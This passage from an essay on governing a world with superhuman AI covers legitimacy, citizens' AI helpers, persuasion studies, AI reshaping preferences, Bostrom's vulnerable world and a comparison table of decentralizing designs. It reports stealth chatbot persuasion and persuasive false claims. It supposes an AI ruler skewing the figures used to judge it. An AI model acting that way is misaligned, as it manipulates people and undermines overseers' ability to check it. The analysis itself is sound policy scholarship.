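Legitimacy fails for a similar reason. People might be unable to follow a superior AI's reasoning even if it published every step. This differs from the problem with COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit more crimes. In 2016 Wisconsin's highest court let judges consult COMPAS as long as they received a warning about its limitations. Its maker kept the method secret, but people could have understood it if the company had published it.

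When one of these six safeguards fails, the others can usually compensate. If a central bank explains itself badly, a parliament's economists can still question its record and politicians can replace its head. But if nobody can judge what an authority does, three of the safeguards fail together, because people can't assess its reasons, hold it to account or contest its decisions.

One objection is that Rost took the conditions from democratic theory, so a superhuman ruler was bound to fail them. Rost replies that not all existing institutions fail, and that central banks largely pass the test of accountability. A better objection is that people often trust what they can't understand because it has worked before, as most patients do with medicine. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority can be legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have good reason to do, and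 people can judge this from its record. Rost considers this the most promising defence of rule by AI. But an AI that ran the economy could influence the figures people used to judge it, and nobody would know how the economy would have done without it. Rost would therefore confine such an AI to areas where people can judge the results. Flood control fits fairly well, since residents can see whether their homes have flooded.

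Citizens could also use their own AI systems to check the one in charge, which Rost's single-AI case leaves open. Suppose the flood-control AI decides to flood some farmland to save a town. If its reasoning is merely long and technical, the farmers' AI can find the steps that matter and explain them, which restores much of their ability to check the decision. If no human could follow the reasoning, the farmers' AI can only tell them whether it agrees. The farmers would then be trusting a different AI, though one they had chosen.

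Helpers that disagree in public would be more useful. Jurors who can't analyse DNA themselves can often decide between two experts who have to answer each other's arguments. People could also test their helpers on old cases where the answer is known. But the helpers would need to be nearly as capable as the AI they were checking. They would also have to run on different models, or they might all miss the same mistake. And the farmers would need a court that could stop the flooding while it heard their case.

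An AI helper can be loyal to its user and still be fooled. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulates AI agents that shop for consumers and tend to favour products in certain positions on a list. The platform and the sellers each learn to exploit this tendency without any agreement between them. When consumers checked half of the recommendations themselves, the harm fell by 59%. When they checked 10% to 20%, a more realistic share according to the paper, it fell by only 9% to 20%. The simulation also assumes that a consumer who overrules the agent picks the best product, whereas citizens who overruled a superior AI could not count on choosing the best option.

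AI representatives and bargaining agents are most vulnerable to this objection because they rely on reasoning that users seldom see. Subsidiarity is also vulnerable, since it requires people to judge which level is more capable. Designs hold up best when anyone can check their results, as villagers in Törbel can by counting cows and Alaskans can by seeing whether their dividend arrived.

### When AI shapes what people want

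Every rule that adds up people's wishes takes those wishes as given. In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo argues that AI could change what people want without their noticing. People notice when they lose a job, and usually when their votes stop mattering, but a new desire feels like their own. AI could make most of the stories and music, choose which ones reach people, and become the friend or adviser with whom people work out what they value. An election would then accurately record wishes that AI had produced.

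Research on persuasion offers a partial test. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and prepared in advance. On a 100-point scale of agreement with a policy, AI moved people about 13 points more than a chat on a neutral subject did. The debaters moved them 8.3 points, professional canvassers 6.9 and ordinary people 4.7.

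The debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI. Afterwards they moved people by 9.7 points, an improvement that could have been due to chance. They matched the AI only when the researchers made it write short messages at human speed. This cut its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12, so its advantage seems to come largely from how much information it can supply. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

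In a further experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. But the effects of the policy conversations faded. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

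Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found a more reassuring result. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For some, the chatbot secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. Others used an ordinary chatbot for the eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points.

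In both experiments, long, openly persuasive conversations worked. There is disagreement about how worrying this is, because people outside a study rarely agree to such conversations. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them, and cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per voter won over, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects in the 2026 American midterm elections. In one campaign that sent voters text messages from an AI chatbot, only 1.7% replied. Tadepalli also points out that Republicans paid for about 90% of AI-generated ads, yet polls underestimated Democrats by around four points in key races. This is weaker evidence, because polls can be wrong for many reasons.

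Hidden persuasion looks weak so far, but the chatbot in the eight-week experiment argued against whatever each user believed, while a company could push all its users in the same direction. If everyone used the same assistant, a one-point shift would reverse a referendum that stood at 50.5% to 49.5%. The experiment also covered only one policy for two months, so it can't show whether Sahoo is right to worry about values that people form over many years.

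Citizens' assemblies may be more exposed to AI persuasion than elections, because their members agree to spend hours reading and listening, while campaigns struggle to get voters' attention. In Taiwan's assembly, a single afternoon sharply reduced support for making platforms disclose their algorithms. The members may have been responding sensibly to good arguments, but an AI that briefed them could overwhelm them with more claims than they had time to check, some of them false.

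Openness about a chatbot's purpose offers some protection. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a notice that told people a chatbot would try to persuade them and showed them the chatbot's instructions. The notice made the chatbot less persuasive on all 60 British policy issues tested, whereas labelling it as AI made little difference. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found in two studies with 3,208 people that a short general warning also helps. An assembly could require such notices for any AI its members use. Someone who wanted to manipulate the members would not volunteer a notice, so the organizers would also have to inspect the systems.

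Sahoo proposes stronger measures. Permanent citizens' assemblies would set binding rules for each new kind of cultural AI before its release, so that members decided before the technology could change their views. An index would track how much of a country's culture people still make, choose and share with each other, and how varied the AI's output is. For example, if people spent three hours talking with each other for every hour with AI, that part of the index would be 0.75. A sharp fall in any part would trigger a review, and companies would have to show that their products had not caused it.

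Such an index would show change early, but not whether the change is bad. A lonely widower who talks to an AI every evening lowers the score but may be better off. Sahoo accepts that a community might knowingly choose more AI in its culture, and that the assemblies would have to respect that choice. The idea that people can't recognize their own loss is also dangerous, because an assembly could use it to dismiss anybody who liked something new. Delaying a product and informing people about it would carry less of this risk than banning it permanently.

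This objection is most serious for quadratic voting, quadratic funding, AI representatives and bargaining agents, which all turn people's current wishes directly into results. Self-governed commons are safer where neighbours still form their opinions by talking to each other. Public funds are the least affected because people receive their dividend whatever they have come to want, although AI may influence how they spend it.

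### Weapons that no vote can stop

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make at home from common materials. If one person in a million would build one, a world of eight billion people would contain 8,000 such people, and police who stopped 99.9% of them would still miss eight.

None of the designs for spreading power would help. Krier's agents could charge a truck for using a street, but someone who wants to destroy a city can't pay for the damage and doesn't care about the price. A vote to forbid the weapon would stop only people who obey it. Bostrom argues that if technology makes mass destruction this easy, civilization will almost certainly be devastated unless governments can watch people closely enough to stop attacks in time and cooperate well enough to do so in every country. In his most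 extreme illustration, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI monitors the recordings.

Spreading powerful AI widely could make the world more dangerous. Suppose a thousand towns each control a system capable of designing a weapon, and each town has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year that somebody will misuse its system. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one misuse in a year is about 63%.

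Centralizing power is also risky, and Bostrom acknowledges that building the means of total control is dangerous even if nobody intends to use them. *Gradual Disempowerment* explains that AI would make this worse because soldiers and police can refuse an order or let others overthrow their rulers, while automated forces might do neither. AI surveillance could also help rulers stop a protest before it gathered. Even a 1% chance each year that someone seized such a system would mean about a 40% chance over fifty years.

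These sums can't settle the argument, because nobody knows the real probabilities or whether a weapon as easy to make as Bostrom's will ever exist. But both dangers favour a central authority that controls as little as possible. For instance, if a biological weapon required made-to-order DNA, the authority could make suppliers screen their orders without putting cameras in anyone's home. This approach works only while weapons require something scarce, which Bostrom's imaginary bomb does not.

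Other limits concern how the authority may act. One body could investigate, a second could authorize force, and a court could free anyone detained by mistake. Arrests could be made by people able to refuse an order. Rome required its dictators to preserve the constitution unchanged. Even so, Rost reports from studies of emergency powers that the arrangements for handing over power tend to be stronger than those for getting it back. All of these limits also take time to apply, and in the worst cases there may be no time. If the world became as vulnerable as Bostrom imagines, people might have to choose between a serious risk of mass death and a serious risk of tyranny.

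Community-run AI fares worst under this objection if communities can modify powerful models as they please. So does any form of polycentric governance that gives many centres access to dangerous technology. Subsidiarity does better because it already moves a task to a higher level when lower levels can't handle it, but it has no reliable way to return that power to them. Voting rules, citizens' assemblies and public funds are largely unaffected, because they can spread influence or income without spreading the ability to build weapons.

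### The designs side by side

Most of the evidence in the table comes from societies that still needed people's work. It therefore shows more about whether a design can function than about whether it would last once AI had replaced that work.

| Design | What it decentralizes | What it assumes about people | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-governed commons | Rules for a shared resource | They know each other and expect to stay | Monitors answered to users in 27 of 29 successful cases and 1 of 9 failures | Users must already control the resource |
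| Subsidiarity | Public decisions | They can do the job well enough locally | National parliaments reached the EU's yellow-card threshold only three times | A superior AI can always claim to do better |
| Quadratic voting | Influence, by strength of feeling | They vote independently and know what they want | It scored 98% in a survey experiment, against 94% for majority voting, which could be chance | Pacts, and control over what is on the ballot |
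| Quadratic funding | The choice of public projects | Each has one account and acts alone | Gitcoin has run rounds since 2019 | Fake accounts and cartels |
| Citizens' assemblies | Advice on laws | A few hundred can study an issue for everyone | Taiwan's 447 participants did slightly better on a quiz afterwards and felt more influential | Governments can ignore them |
| Community-run AI | Control of AI systems | They will take the time to oversee them | Talks on AI in British social care led companies to write a voluntary pledge | Commercial systems may be cheaper and better |
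| AI representatives | Places in a debate | They will check what agents say for them | 746 Americans rated representation 6.9 out of 10, against 7.6 for taking part | Many agents can make the same mistake |
| Bargaining agents | Everyday deals | They have something to trade | Agents for 69 Anthropic employees made 186 deals | Deals that need everyone's consent, and unequal agents |
| Public funds | Income from AI | They will defend their payments politically | Alaska has paid dividends since 1982 with no detectable fall in employment | Politicians can cut the payments |
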